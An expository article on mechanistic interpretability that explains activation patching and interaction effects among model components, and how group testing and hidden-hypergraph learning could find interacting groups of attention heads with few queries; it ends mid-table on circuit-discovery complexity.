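# Finding interacting groups of model components with few measurements

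## Components, interventions and interactions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the work concerns large language models, which predict how a given text, the prompt, continues. To learn which parts matter for some behaviour, researchers interfere with a part while the model runs and measure how much the behaviour degrades. They usually do this to one part at a time.

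Removing parts one at a time can mislead when the parts depend on each other. Two parts may do the same job, so that removing either alone changes nothing but removing both destroys the behaviour. Or several parts may form a chain that fails if any one of them is removed. Removing them one at a time then identifies every part but does not show that they belong to the same chain. Testing all pairs and triples would reveal these dependencies, but a large model has far too many to test.

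Researchers in other fields have worked on similar problems. Group testing grew out of pooled blood tests, in which one test covers many people. Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from few measurements when most of the signal is zero. Cooperative game theory divides a joint payoff among players who depend on one another. Methods from all three can find interacting groups with few runs of the model, under conditions that a real model may not meet.

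### Measuring one component at a time

A component is any internal part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons, which processes each position separately. A component's activation is the value it computes on a given prompt. Researchers can choose components of different sizes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists whole layers, attention heads, single neurons and learned features (directions that an auxiliary network extracts from the activations), and recommends starting with the larger components.

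The choice of components determines the size of the search. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*). Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use finer components. They count each neuron separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt, which gives 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla 70B, a larger model.

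The score is a number that measures the behaviour being studied, such as accuracy on a set of problems or how much more strongly the model predicts the right next word than a wrong one. A query is one evaluation of the score with a chosen set of components altered. It requires one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) per prompt.

Ablation, the oldest way to alter a component, replaces its output with zero, an average, or its value from another prompt. Bair and colleagues measure a head's importance by setting its output to zero and recording the drop in accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda consider zero a slightly arbitrary choice because a zero activation has no special meaning in the network. They also note that zeros and averages tend to push the model further from its ordinary operating states than values from a real prompt do.

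A better reason for them to prefer another prompt is that it lets them control which information they change. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome", an active head may encode that the text is English, that it concerns a place, and which landmark it names. Zeroing the head removes all of this information. Replacing its activation with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

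This targeted replacement is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the first prompt while overwriting one component with the stored value, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. Call the first prompt x (the clean prompt) and the second x′ (the corrupted one). Let L(x) be the score on the clean prompt and n(x) the activation of component n. The patching effect of n is then

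E(n) = L(x) − L(x, with n set to n(x′)).

Kramár and colleagues subtract in the other order and take the absolute value, because they want only the size of the effect. In practice, researchers average over many prompt pairs. Each component needs its own query, so measuring every head in Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 queries.

Attribution patching avoids the sweep by estimating. Treat the score as a function of the activation of n alone and expand it to first order around the clean value n(x). The change in score is then roughly the change in activation times the slope, and the estimate is

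Ê(n) = (n(x) − n(x′)) · ∂L/∂n,

with the gradient ∂L/∂n taken at the clean run. One forward pass on each prompt supplies n(x) and n(x′) for every component in the model. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies every ∂L/∂n. Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair therefore yield all the estimates, whether the model has a thousand components or a billion.

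The estimates can be badly off, and for some scores they fail completely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) gives the example of a score that measures the distance between the altered output and the clean output. That distance is at its minimum, zero, on the clean run, so the gradient and every estimate are also zero. A more basic limit for groups is that attribution patching returns one number per component, and adding these numbers to predict a group's effect assumes that its members do not interact.

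### The effect of a set

To state what interacting means, it helps to forget the network's wiring and treat the model as a function on sets. Let f(S) be the score after ablating the set S, and f(∅) the score of the intact model. The effect of S is the drop it causes:

E(S) = f(∅) − f(S).

For a single component this is the single effect. For a pair of components i and j, the interaction is whatever the single effects leave unexplained:

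I(i, j) = E({i, j}) − E(i) − E(j).

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions, but with the model's whole vector of output values in place of a single score. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for activation patching. The effect of patching a set equals the sum of the single patching effects plus one interaction term for every subset with two or more members. So even exact measurements of the single effects may not predict the effect of patching the components together.

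Suppose the score is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not, and only components A and B matter. The two extremes are a jointly necessary pair, in which both components must be intact for the behaviour to occur, and a backup pair, in which either one is enough.

| Ablated | Jointly necessary: score | Jointly necessary: effect | Backup: score | Backup: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
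| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Interaction** | | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |

A sweep of single ablations finds both members of the jointly necessary pair, each with an effect of 1, but it does not show that they work together, since two components could also contribute to the score independently. If A and B each contributed half a point independently, the single effects would be ½ and ½, the joint effect 1 and the interaction 0. Only the joint query distinguishes the cases. The sweep misses both members of the backup pair. Researchers have found backup heads in GPT-2, an early language model.

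Measuring the intact model more sensitively would not fix the sweep. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single effect, yet differ completely once another component is removed. Any score built from those three quantities, including attribution patching, must therefore rank the two equally.

### Restoring instead of ablating

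A researcher can also patch in the other direction, starting from a run on the corrupted prompt, where the behaviour is absent, and restoring one component at a time to its clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call the usual direction noising. In the toy table, denoising starts from the row where both components are out and the score is 0. Restoring A alone leads to the row where only B is out. The backup pair scores 1 there, so denoising finds A, and it finds B in the same way. The score for the jointly necessary pair stays at 0, so denoising misses both components.

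Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, state this as a general result about AND gates (jointly necessary inputs) and OR gates (backup inputs). They also analyze greedy search, which leaves out a component once its removal seems harmless. If ablating one member of a backup pair changes nothing, the search leaves it out, and the other member becomes indispensable. The search therefore keeps only one of the two, and the order of testing determines which. The paper proposes running the search with both ablation and restoration and comparing the results. Connections that only ablation finds belong to AND gates, those that only restoration finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find contribute additively.

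This takes only about twice as many measurements as a single sweep, and it works for gates that feed the output directly, which is the case Chen and colleagues analyse. It can fail when the behaviour requires both (A or B) and (C or D), with the two halves reaching the output separately. Ablating any one component changes nothing, because its partner is still there, and restoring any one changes nothing either, because the other half is still corrupted. Both sweeps therefore give all four components a score of zero, even though all four are part of the mechanism. Ablating A and B together would reveal their role, but that requires measuring a pair and knowing which pair to measure.

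### Möbius coefficients and larger groups

The number of components in an interaction is its order. The definition extends beyond pairs through the Möbius transform, a standard tool of combinatorics. The Möbius coefficient of a set T is the part of its effect that belongs to exactly T and to none of its subsets:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) E(A), summed over all subsets A of T,

where |T| is the number of members of T. For a single component the coefficient is the single effect, and for a pair it is the interaction above. For a triple it is the joint effect, minus the three pair effects, plus the three single effects. Going back is simpler: the effect of any set is the sum of the coefficients of all its non-empty subsets. The transform loses nothing, so a full list of coefficients amounts to a full list of effects.

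A group of three components shows why one might want to include higher-order interactions. Suppose the behaviour occurs whenever at least two of A, B and C are intact. Ablating any one component has an effect of 0 and ablating any two has an effect of 1, so each of the three pairs has an interaction of +1. These pair coefficients sum to 3, but ablating all three components has an effect of only 1, so the coefficient of the triple must be −2.

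The −2 means that A and B back each other up while C is intact, but both become necessary once C is gone. The interaction between A and B measured without C is 1 − 2 = −1. Because their relationship depends on context, a single number for the pair cannot describe it. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) address this by keeping two numbers per pair, the largest positive and the largest negative interaction over all contexts. This is more informative but requires many more measurements, since the contexts are themselves sets of components.

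### Which way the signs run

Much of the mathematics of interactions comes from work on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. There the function runs over the players who are present. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, write F(T) for the model's output when only the features in T are present, and measure the interaction of i and j as

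F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T).

When T is empty, this is the Möbius coefficient of the pair, as the two-player example in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that it is positive when the presence of one feature increases the other's contribution.

We can apply this to the toy pairs by treating retained components as the players. In the jointly necessary pair, B adds nothing without A and 1 with it, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. In the backup pair, B adds 1 without A and nothing with it, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Both signs are opposite to those in the ablation table. If the rest of the model is in the same state in both calculations, interactions of even order change sign and those of odd order keep it.

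The two calculations often hold the rest of the model in different states. An interaction computed from ablations compares states in which everything else is intact, while a Möbius coefficient over retained components compares states in which everything else is absent. In the two-out-of-three example, A and B are backups when C is intact and jointly necessary when C is absent. Both calculations give +1, so flipping the sign of one to get the other would give the wrong answer.

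Aghilar and colleagues describe the common practice of calling a positive pair score synergy and a negative one redundancy. These labels fit functions of retained components, but some studies also apply them to ablation effects, where they mislead in the simplest case.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablates pairs of attention heads in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles. For two heads in the first layer, ablating both causes a drop of 0.732, while the drops from ablating each alone sum to 2.244. The paper interprets the difference, −1.512, as strong redundancy and cites the high similarity between the heads as support. But if the heads could stand in for each other, ablating either one alone should have a small effect, and here at least one of the single drops must be 1.122 or more. Two heads that are jointly necessary also produce large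 single drops and a negative interaction, so a negative sign is not enough to distinguish redundancy from joint necessity.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same formula and labels for heads and neurons in medical language models. Its one clear result, −1.806 in AlphaMed-8B, is ambiguous in the same way, and it is a single measurement that nobody has repeated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use the ablation formula. They read a negative value as one component depending on another and a positive value as backup, which agrees with the toy pairs.

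### Why nobody tests every group

The obvious search is to measure everything. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B the counts are:

| Group size | Number of groups | Time at one query per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 523,776 | 6 days |
| 3 | 178,433,024 | 5.7 years |

One second per query is a round, illustrative figure. With 100 prompts per query, the pairs alone take 52 million forward passes and the triples nearly 18 billion. A determined laboratory could therefore test all pairs of heads, but hardly all triples. For neurons, even testing all pairs is infeasible, because 2.7 billion components form more than 10^18 pairs.

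Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Understand* that computing the Möbius transform of an arbitrary function of n inputs takes all 2^n queries. Any faster method has to assume something about the function, and the most important assumptions are sparsity, low order, monotonicity and low noise.

Sparsity means that only a few effects or interactions differ much from zero, and low order means that those few involve small groups. If the interactions among 1,024 heads stop at pairs, 524,801 numbers are enough to describe the model's response to every possible ablation, instead of 2^1024. If only a few dozen of those numbers are large, it may be possible to find them without measuring the rest. Kang and colleagues tested both assumptions on three models with about 20 inputs each, few enough to compute the whole transform. A few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients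 reproduced the functions almost exactly, and most of the weight was at low orders. These were interactions among input features such as words, so the evidence is only suggestive for internal components.

Whether a function is sparse can also depend on whether it is written in terms of retained or ablated components. For a jointly necessary group of ten components, the function over retained components has a single non-zero Möbius coefficient, that of the whole group. Over ablated components, every non-empty subset has an effect of 1, and all 1,023 of their coefficients are non-zero, with +1 for subsets of odd size and −1 for subsets of even size. The reverse is true for a backup group of ten, which has one non-zero coefficient over ablated components and 1,023 over retained ones. A method that exploits sparsity may therefore find one kind of group easily but have difficulty finding the other.

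A behaviour is monotone if ablating more components can never restore it. If a monotone behaviour survives the ablation of 512 heads, it would also survive the ablation of any subset of them, so a single query shows that ablating any one of the 130,816 pairs among them would not break it. Real models are not always monotone. In the particle-jet model, ablating both first-layer heads did less damage (0.732) than ablating the more important of the two alone (at least 1.122), so removing the second head undid part of the damage.

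The remaining obstacle is noise, which grows with the order of the interaction. An accuracy measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 0.05. A pair interaction combines four such scores, which doubles the error to 0.1 if the errors are independent, and a triple combines eight, for an error of 0.14. Errors of this size hardly matter for toy groups with interactions of ±1, but they would make an interaction of 0.05 undetectable. Aghilar and colleagues use the same random replacement values in all four measurements for a pair, so that part of the error cancels. They prove that this helps when the scores of sets that differ by one member vary together strongly enough.

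## Proofs about yes-or-no tests: group testing and hidden hypergraphs

Group testing, applied to model components, means ablating many at once and clearing them all if a monotone behaviour survives. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace the method to the 1940s, when the United States had to screen large numbers of conscripts for syphilis. The disease was rare, so nearly every blood test came back negative and gave doctors little information. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing the blood of many soldiers and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive result means at least one of them is infected.

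The abstract problem has n items, of which d are important, and a test on a set is positive if the set contains at least one important item. For a neural network, the items are components. A test ablates a set of components and is positive if the behaviour fails. A component is important if ablating it alone makes the behaviour fail.

### How few tests can be enough

Dorfman's procedure tests the pools in the first round, then tests every member of each positive pool individually in the second. Suppose five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B are important for some behaviour. Pools of 14 heads require 74 tests in the first round. At most five pools are positive, so the second round requires at most 70 more. The total is at most 144 tests, compared with 1,024 for ablating every head individually.

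A counting argument limits how far anyone can improve on this. Each test has two possible answers, so T tests can produce at most 2^T different patterns of answers. There are C(n, d) ways to choose d important items from n, and each must produce a different pattern, or else the searcher could not tell them apart. Therefore

T ≥ log₂ C(n, d).

There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose 5 heads from 1,024. Forty-three yes-or-no tests can produce only 8.8 trillion patterns of answers, so at least 44 are needed to guarantee finding the right set, even if each test depends on the earlier answers. Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013) prove in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* that if every set of d items among n is equally likely, the chance of finding the right one with T tests is at most 2^T / C(n, d). Here that limit is 12% with 40 tests and 0.2% with 34.

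Binary splitting comes close to this bound. In its simplest form, the researcher ablates half of the heads. If the behaviour fails, that half contains an important head; otherwise, the other half does. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 heads to one. The researcher sets that head aside and starts again on the rest, so finding five heads takes 50 tests. If the number of important heads is unknown, the researcher also needs one test before each round and one after the last to check whether any are left, which brings the total to 56.

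The waste is in the early tests of each round. Half of the heads will contain at least one of five important ones about 97% of the time, so the first answer is nearly always the same. F. K. Hwang's generalised binary splitting, published in 1972, starts with smaller groups:

1. Choose a group size, a power of two, for which both answers are about equally likely. For 5 heads among 1,024 this is 128, since a random group of 128 contains none of the five about 51% of the time.
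2. Ablate a group of that size. If the behaviour survives, clear the whole group and return to step 1 with the remaining heads.
3. If the behaviour fails, ablate only the first half of the group. If it still fails, continue with that half. If it survives, clear that half and continue with the other. Seven such steps reduce 128 heads to one.
4. Record that head, put back those that no test has cleared, and return to step 1 with the new counts.

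A negative group therefore takes one test and clears 128 heads, while a positive group takes eight tests and yields one important head. Baldassini and colleagues give the guarantee as log₂ C(n, d) + d tests, which is 48 here.

| Method, for 5 important heads among 1,024 | Tests |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | 1,024 |
| Dorfman's two rounds | 144 |
| Repeated binary splitting | 50 |
| Hwang's generalised splitting | 48 |
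| Lower bound for any method | 44 |

Interpretability researchers use the same idea when they patch whole blocks of components first and subdivide only the blocks that matter.

The saving depends on important heads being rare. Aldridge and colleagues report a proof that no adaptive method with guaranteed recovery beats individual tests once at least 36.9% of the items are important (378 of the 1,024 heads). Hwang's method also requires knowing d, which is unknown in a new model. Yao, Nikolopoulos and Fragouli (2023), in *A Diagonal Splitting Algorithm for Adaptive Group Testing*, remove this requirement by testing groups of several sizes in parallel. Their method takes at most log₂ n rounds (ten here), which would suit a laboratory that can run many queries at once. When important items are very rare, it needs more tests than ordinary splitting. Finding a single important head among 1,024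 takes it 38 tests on average, compared with ten for ordinary splitting.

If all the tests have to run in one round, the price depends on how much certainty the researcher wants. A simple design called COMP puts each item into each test at random, then clears every item that appears in a negative test and declares the rest important. By the bound that Baldassini and colleagues quote, 189 random tests would find the five heads with a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,024. Designs that must never fail are more expensive. Kowalski and Pajak, in *Scalable and Efficient Non-adaptive Deterministic Group Testing*, give a lower bound of order d² log n / log d for yes-or-no answers. If each answer instead gave the number of important items in the set, about d log n / log d queries would do, so much of the cost comes from reducing each measurement to one bit. (Group testing is also a subroutine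 in fast methods for the Möbius transform.)

### Why splitting misses backup groups

All of these guarantees assume that a positive set contains an item that would be positive alone. Jointly necessary components satisfy this, so group testing finds them all, but like ablating components one at a time, it does not show which of them belong together. The assumption fails for a backup group because a set is positive only when it contains the whole group.

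Suppose that heads 200 and 700 back each other up and no other head matters. Ablating all 1,024 heads breaks the behaviour, so simple binary splitting begins. Ablating heads 1 to 512 does no harm, because head 700 is intact. The search clears those heads, restores them, and moves to the second half. Head 200 now stays intact for the rest of the round, so no further test breaks the behaviour, and each time the search moves to the later half of what is left. It ends at head 1,024, which does nothing. The next round ends at head 1,023, and so on down to head 700. By then the search has named 325 heads, only one of which belongs to the pair, and has missed head 200.

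Hwang's version fails differently, usually by declaring every head in the model negative. A group of 128 that contains head 700 has only a 12% chance of also containing head 200, and if it doesn't, every group tests negative.

One can avoid this problem if the model has exactly one backup group and nothing else that matters. The behaviour survives whenever at least one member of the group is intact, so one can treat the intact components as the tested set and survival as the positive answer, which is classical group testing again. A single backup group of five heads would take at most 48 queries. However, the first query would keep 128 heads intact and ablate the other 896, and a real model is unlikely to keep working after that. This method fails with two backup groups, because the behaviour then survives only if each group has an intact member.

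### Learning a hidden hypergraph

Complex group testing drops the assumption that one important item is enough to make a test positive. Some groups of items are hidden among the n items, and a test is positive only if the tested set contains at least one whole group. The classical problem is the special case in which every group has one item. Bui and Scarlett (2023) note in *Concomitant Group Testing* that complex group testing is the same problem as learning a hidden hypergraph, which is a graph whose edges can each join any number of points instead of just two. Here the points are components, the edges are the hidden groups, and each query tests whether the ablated set contains a complete edge.

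No search can find a group that contains a smaller group. If ablating head A alone breaks the behaviour, every set containing A tests positive, so the tests can't show whether A also forms a backup pair with B.

*On Multistage Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) proves the main theorem on adaptive search. If n items contain at most s groups, each with at most ℓ members, about s · ℓ · log₂ n queries are enough to find all the groups. The counting argument shows that this is the best possible as n grows. For five pairs among 1,024 heads, the formula gives 100 queries. The counting lower bound for exactly five pairs is 89, and testing every pair separately would take 523,776 queries.

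Their algorithm repeats three steps.

The first step finds one new member of some group. It starts from a set whose ablation breaks the behaviour because of a group not yet found, and does a binary search on that set. Unlike in an ordinary binary search, when ablating a half leaves the behaviour intact, that half stays ablated while the search moves to the other half. There is therefore always one ablated set that leaves the behaviour intact and a larger one that breaks it, and the search narrows the difference between them to a single component, which completes a group. Members found earlier stay ablated throughout if they belong to the starting set.

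The second step looks for complete groups among the members found so far. It ablates subsets of up to ℓ of these members, leaving everything else intact, and records the smallest subsets that break the behaviour.

The third step checks for groups that haven't been found yet. It ablates every component except a few members of the known groups, chosen so that no known group is completely ablated. If the behaviour still fails, the ablated set must contain another group, and the next binary search starts from that set. If the behaviour survives for every such choice of spared components, the search ends.

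For heads 200 and 700, the search first ablates every head, which breaks the behaviour (1 query). It then starts a binary search. Ablating heads 1 to 512 does no harm, so they stay ablated. Ablating heads 513 to 768 as well breaks the behaviour, and the binary search continues until it finds head 700 (10 queries in all). Ablating head 700 alone does no harm (1 query), so the group must contain another head. A second binary search, with head 700 ablated throughout, finds head 200 (10 queries). Ablating head 200 alone does no harm, but ablating both heads breaks the behaviour (2 queries). The search then ablates everything except head 200, everything except head 700, and everything except both (3 queries), and the behaviour survives each time. The total is 27 queries, 20 of them for the two binary searches.

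### What the formula leaves out

The bound of s · ℓ · log₂ n is asymptotic: it holds when the number and size of the groups stay fixed while n grows without limit. The full bound in D'yachkov and colleagues is

s · ℓ · (log₂ n + F₁ + F₂ + 1),

where F₁ and F₂ are the costs of the second and third steps. Both steps are exhaustive searches. Their cost does not depend on n, so it disappears from the asymptotic formula, but it grows very quickly with s and ℓ.

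The third step is the worse of the two. If the s groups do not overlap, each group of ℓ members can be left incomplete in 2^ℓ − 1 ways, so the final check has to go through (2^ℓ − 1)^s combinations. For five pairs that is 243 queries, already more than the 100 given by the asymptotic formula. For ten triples it is 282 million, more than the 178 million triples in the whole model. Monotonicity reduces the check to ℓ^s queries, because it is then enough to spare exactly one member of each group. That is 32 queries for the five pairs and 59,049 for the ten triples, for which the asymptotic formula gives 300.

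Better algorithms can shrink these extra terms but cannot remove them in general. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) cites Angluin and Chen's lower bound of order (2s/ℓ)^(ℓ/2) for arbitrary groups. For 100 groups of up to six components, that is 37,000 queries up to a constant factor, compared with 6,000 for s · ℓ · log₂ n. The hard cases are those where the groups overlap in complicated ways.

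The problem is much easier if no component belongs to more than one group. Bui and Scarlett study tests that are positive when the tested set contains at least one item from each of several disjoint sets. Backup groups fit this model if the tested set is the set of intact components, because the behaviour survives exactly when every backup group has an intact member. Their adaptive method takes on the order of s² log n + Σ sᵢ log(n/sᵢ) queries, where sᵢ is the size of the i-th group. For ten triples, this is about 1,250, times a constant that they do not work out. This bound avoids the exponential term, so it would be useful to know whether backup groups in real models overlap.

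### Fixing the queries in advance

Adaptive searches must wait for each answer before choosing the next query. Non-adaptive designs avoid the wait by fixing all queries in advance. This requires modestly more queries in classical group testing, but usually many more for hypergraphs. To reveal a group, a query must ablate all of its members while leaving at least one member of every other group intact. An adaptive search can construct such a query once it has found some of the groups, but a non-adaptive design must include one for every possible group and every possible choice of members to leave intact.

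D'yachkov and colleagues show that the number of tests needed by a design that never fails grows roughly as s^(ℓ+1) · log n, up to a factor of log s and constants that depend on ℓ. The adaptive formula grows as s · ℓ · log n. For ten triples, the factors in front of log n are 10,000 and 30, respectively. They also prove that two rounds can match the adaptive formula for almost all hypergraphs. The first round repeatedly divides the components at random into s blocks until each block contains a complete group. The second round then searches all the blocks in parallel.

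This result, too, omits a large constant. For five disjoint pairs, a random division into five blocks succeeds with probability 5!/5^10, or about 1 in 81,000. Each division takes five queries, so the first round would need about 400,000 queries, not many fewer than the 523,776 needed to test every pair. The proof can omit this number only because it does not grow with n.

More recent work reduces the number of queries by assuming that the groups are random. Austhof and colleagues use a model in which every set of k components has the same small probability of being a group, independently of the others. Let m be the expected number of groups. For arbitrary pairs, a non-adaptive search needs at least on the order of m² log n queries (until that exceeds n²). For random groups of any fixed size, they show that on the order of m log n can be enough. Their simplest method extends COMP. Each query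 ablates a random selection of components, and the method rules out a candidate group as soon as all its members appear together in a query that does no harm. The guaranteed chance of success is only some positive constant.

After the queries, a computer still has to check the candidates, which for triples takes at least on the order of n³ steps. Pham and Ta (2026), in *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs*, keep the number of queries at order m log n and reduce the work afterwards to about m^(5/3) log n steps, with an additional factor of log² m when groups are sparser. Their method divides the components into blocks, rules out combinations of three blocks that occur together in a harmless query, and splits only the remaining blocks further. The probability that it recovers all triples approaches 1 as n grows. For 1,024 heads the speedup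 hardly matters, because a computer can check all 178 million triples against a list of answers without running the model. A million learned features form more than 10^17 triples, which would be impractical to check one by one.

The random model is a strong assumption because it makes every component about equally likely to belong to a group, whereas the groups in a trained network may well share a few central components.

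### Applying the theorems to a neural network

No published work appears to apply hypergraph learning to the components of a large language model. It is usually applied in chemistry and genomics, for example to find which chemicals react with each other. Kowalski and Pajak mention a use of classical group testing in deep networks, but to speed up the forward pass. The closest work on language models is by Bair and colleagues, who use compressed sensing to find the k most important heads for a task but do not identify which of those heads form groups.

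To apply hypergraph learning to a language model, one would first have to turn a continuous score into a yes or a no. The obvious way is to use a threshold, such as counting the behaviour as failed if accuracy drops by at least 0.5. But a threshold can create groups where there are no interactions. If ten heads each contribute 0.1 to the accuracy independently, all their interactions are zero and ten numbers describe them completely. Yet with the threshold at 0.5, any five of them form a group, so the search has to find 252 groups. A threshold can also hide an interaction. If two heads back each other up but losing both lowers accuracy by only 0.2, the pair doesn't reach the threshold alone and shows up only as part of larger groups with other heads.

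The groups must also be few and small, which is doubtful because the searches ablate so much of the model. The adaptive algorithm begins by ablating every component and then half of them. With ten hidden triples, a random design has to ablate about 41% of the heads in each query to make both answers about equally likely. Aldridge and colleagues point out that a large blood pool might dilute the syphilis antigens until the test misses them. In a neural network, the danger is instead a false positive, where a large ablation breaks the behaviour through general damage even though it contains no small group that would.

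In hypergraph terms, general damage means a great many groups or very large ones. If ablating any 512 heads broke the behaviour but ablating a single head never did, and if all the groups were pairs, there would be at least 515 of them, by Turán's theorem on graphs. The search would then use its queries to list ways to damage a model. Restricting the search to a few dozen candidate heads and leaving the rest intact would limit the damage but would miss any group with a member outside the candidates.

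Monotonicity matters because every method rules out components or groups after a negative answer. If ablating heads A and B breaks the behaviour but also ablating C restores it, a query containing all three is negative, and the extended COMP method permanently rules out the pair A and B. This is a practical concern because in the particle-jet classifier, ablating a second head undid part of the damage from the first. The adaptive search is somewhat more robust. Each binary search still ends at a component whose ablation turns a working model into a failing one, given what else is ablated. But without monotonicity, that component need not belong to any small group, and the final check no longer proves that the search has found everything.

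Finally, the answers are noisy. With 100 prompts, the standard error can be 0.05, in which case a set whose true accuracy is 0.05 from the threshold gets the wrong answer about one time in six. Using 400 prompts, four times as many, reduces this to about 2%. In ordinary binary splitting, a single wrong answer can ruin a search. A false negative on a group of 128 heads rules out every head in the group, including any important ones, and an error during the halving leads the search to an unimportant head.

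Teo and Scarlett (2021), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search*, study classical group testing when some answers are wrong. They assume that each answer is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. The simple remedy is to repeat each test and take the majority answer. If 11% of answers are wrong, 15 repetitions bring the error below 0.1%, so Hwang's 48 tests become 720. Noisy binary search needs fewer tests. The version in their experiments gives every candidate a weight and lowers the weights of those that each answer makes less likely, rather than discarding half of the candidates, so later answers can correct a mistake. At the same error rate, their formula for the best variant gives about 82 tests for five important heads, ignoring lower-order terms. For hypergraphs, Austhof and colleagues mention a 2018 paper by Abasi on non-adaptive learning when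 up to a fixed fraction of the answers may be wrong.

Errors in tests on a language model do not quite fit the assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. Running the same ablation on the same prompts again gives essentially the same score, so repeating a test helps only with new prompts. The error rate also varies between sets. It is negligible for sets far from the threshold and close to one half for sets near it, and no number of repetitions will settle the answer for a set exactly at the threshold.

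## Proofs about finding one smallest group

Learning a hidden hypergraph means finding every group whose ablation breaks the behaviour. A researcher may need only one circuit, which is a set of components that still produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. The whole model is trivially a circuit, so the task is to find a small one.

Suppose a behaviour occurs if component A is intact, or if B, C and D are all intact. The set {B, C, D} is a subset-minimal circuit, because leaving out any of its members breaks the behaviour. {A} is also subset-minimal, and it is cardinally minimal because no circuit is smaller. A search could aim to find every important group (here both circuits), any one subset-minimal circuit, or the smallest circuit. If the behaviour is monotone, finding one subset-minimal circuit takes at most one query per component, but finding the smallest circuit can be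 infeasible even in a modest network.

### Deleting one component at a time

Chen and colleagues analyse the simplest search, which is greedy. It tries removing each component in some order and leaves it out if its removal does no harm. This takes 1,024 queries for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. In the example, trying the components in the order A, B, C, D leaves {B, C, D}, and the reverse order leaves {A}.

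Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the circuit the search finds is subset-minimal if the behaviour is monotone. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller one, and let c be a component of the final circuit that the smaller one lacks. When the search tried to remove c, every component of the smaller circuit was still intact. By monotonicity, the behaviour would have remained without c, so the search would have removed c.

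They also give an example where the search fails because the behaviour is not monotone. Three hidden neurons, v₁, v₂ and v₃, each pass on the input x, a number between 0 and 1, and the output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃. The behaviour counts as intact only if the output is exactly x.

| Ablated | Output |
|---|---|
| nothing | x |
| v₁ | 0 |
| v₂ | 2x |
| v₃ | 0 |
| v₁ and v₂ | x |

Removing any one of the neurons v₁, v₂ and v₃ breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps all three. But v₃ alone is enough to produce the behaviour, because v₁ and v₂ cancel each other out. Repeating the search until a full pass removes nothing would not help, since that only guarantees that no single component can be removed without breaking the behaviour. For 1,024 heads, it could also take 524,800 queries, as many as testing every head and every pair.

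A halving search needs just ten queries for 1,024 heads, but it guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit, meaning one with at least one member it cannot do without. It runs the binary search from hypergraph learning once, keeping each half ablated if that does no harm. The circuit consists of the head where the search ends and every head after it. For the backup pair of heads 200 and 700, the search returns heads 700 to 1,024, of which only head 700 is needed.

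For a monotone behaviour, repeating the halving fixes this. The search keeps head 700, checks whether the heads it has kept so far are enough, and if not, halves the rest of the list again. Each round adds one head that the final circuit needs, and the search ends with the same circuit as one-by-one deletion in the same order. A circuit of k heads takes at most 11k queries, so one of 20 heads takes at most 220. One-by-one deletion has a lower maximum number of queries once the circuit has more than 93 heads.

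### Why the smallest circuit is harder to find

Query complexity is the number of model runs. Computing time covers every step of the calculation, including the steps that decide what to run next. Either can be large while the other is small.

Suppose a model has 20 components, and a behaviour survives with any 11 intact and fails with 10 or fewer, except that one particular set of 10 may also be enough. In the worst case, someone who can only run the model has to test all 184,756 sets of 10 to find out whether that exception exists, however fast the computer. Someone who already knows every group that breaks the behaviour needs no further runs, but finding the smallest circuit from that list may still take a very long time.

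In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse computing time, assuming that the algorithm can read all the network's weights. They study multi-layer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons feeds the next; transformers contain such networks as blocks. They count a problem as tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. NP-hard problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

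| Task | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | tractable | open |
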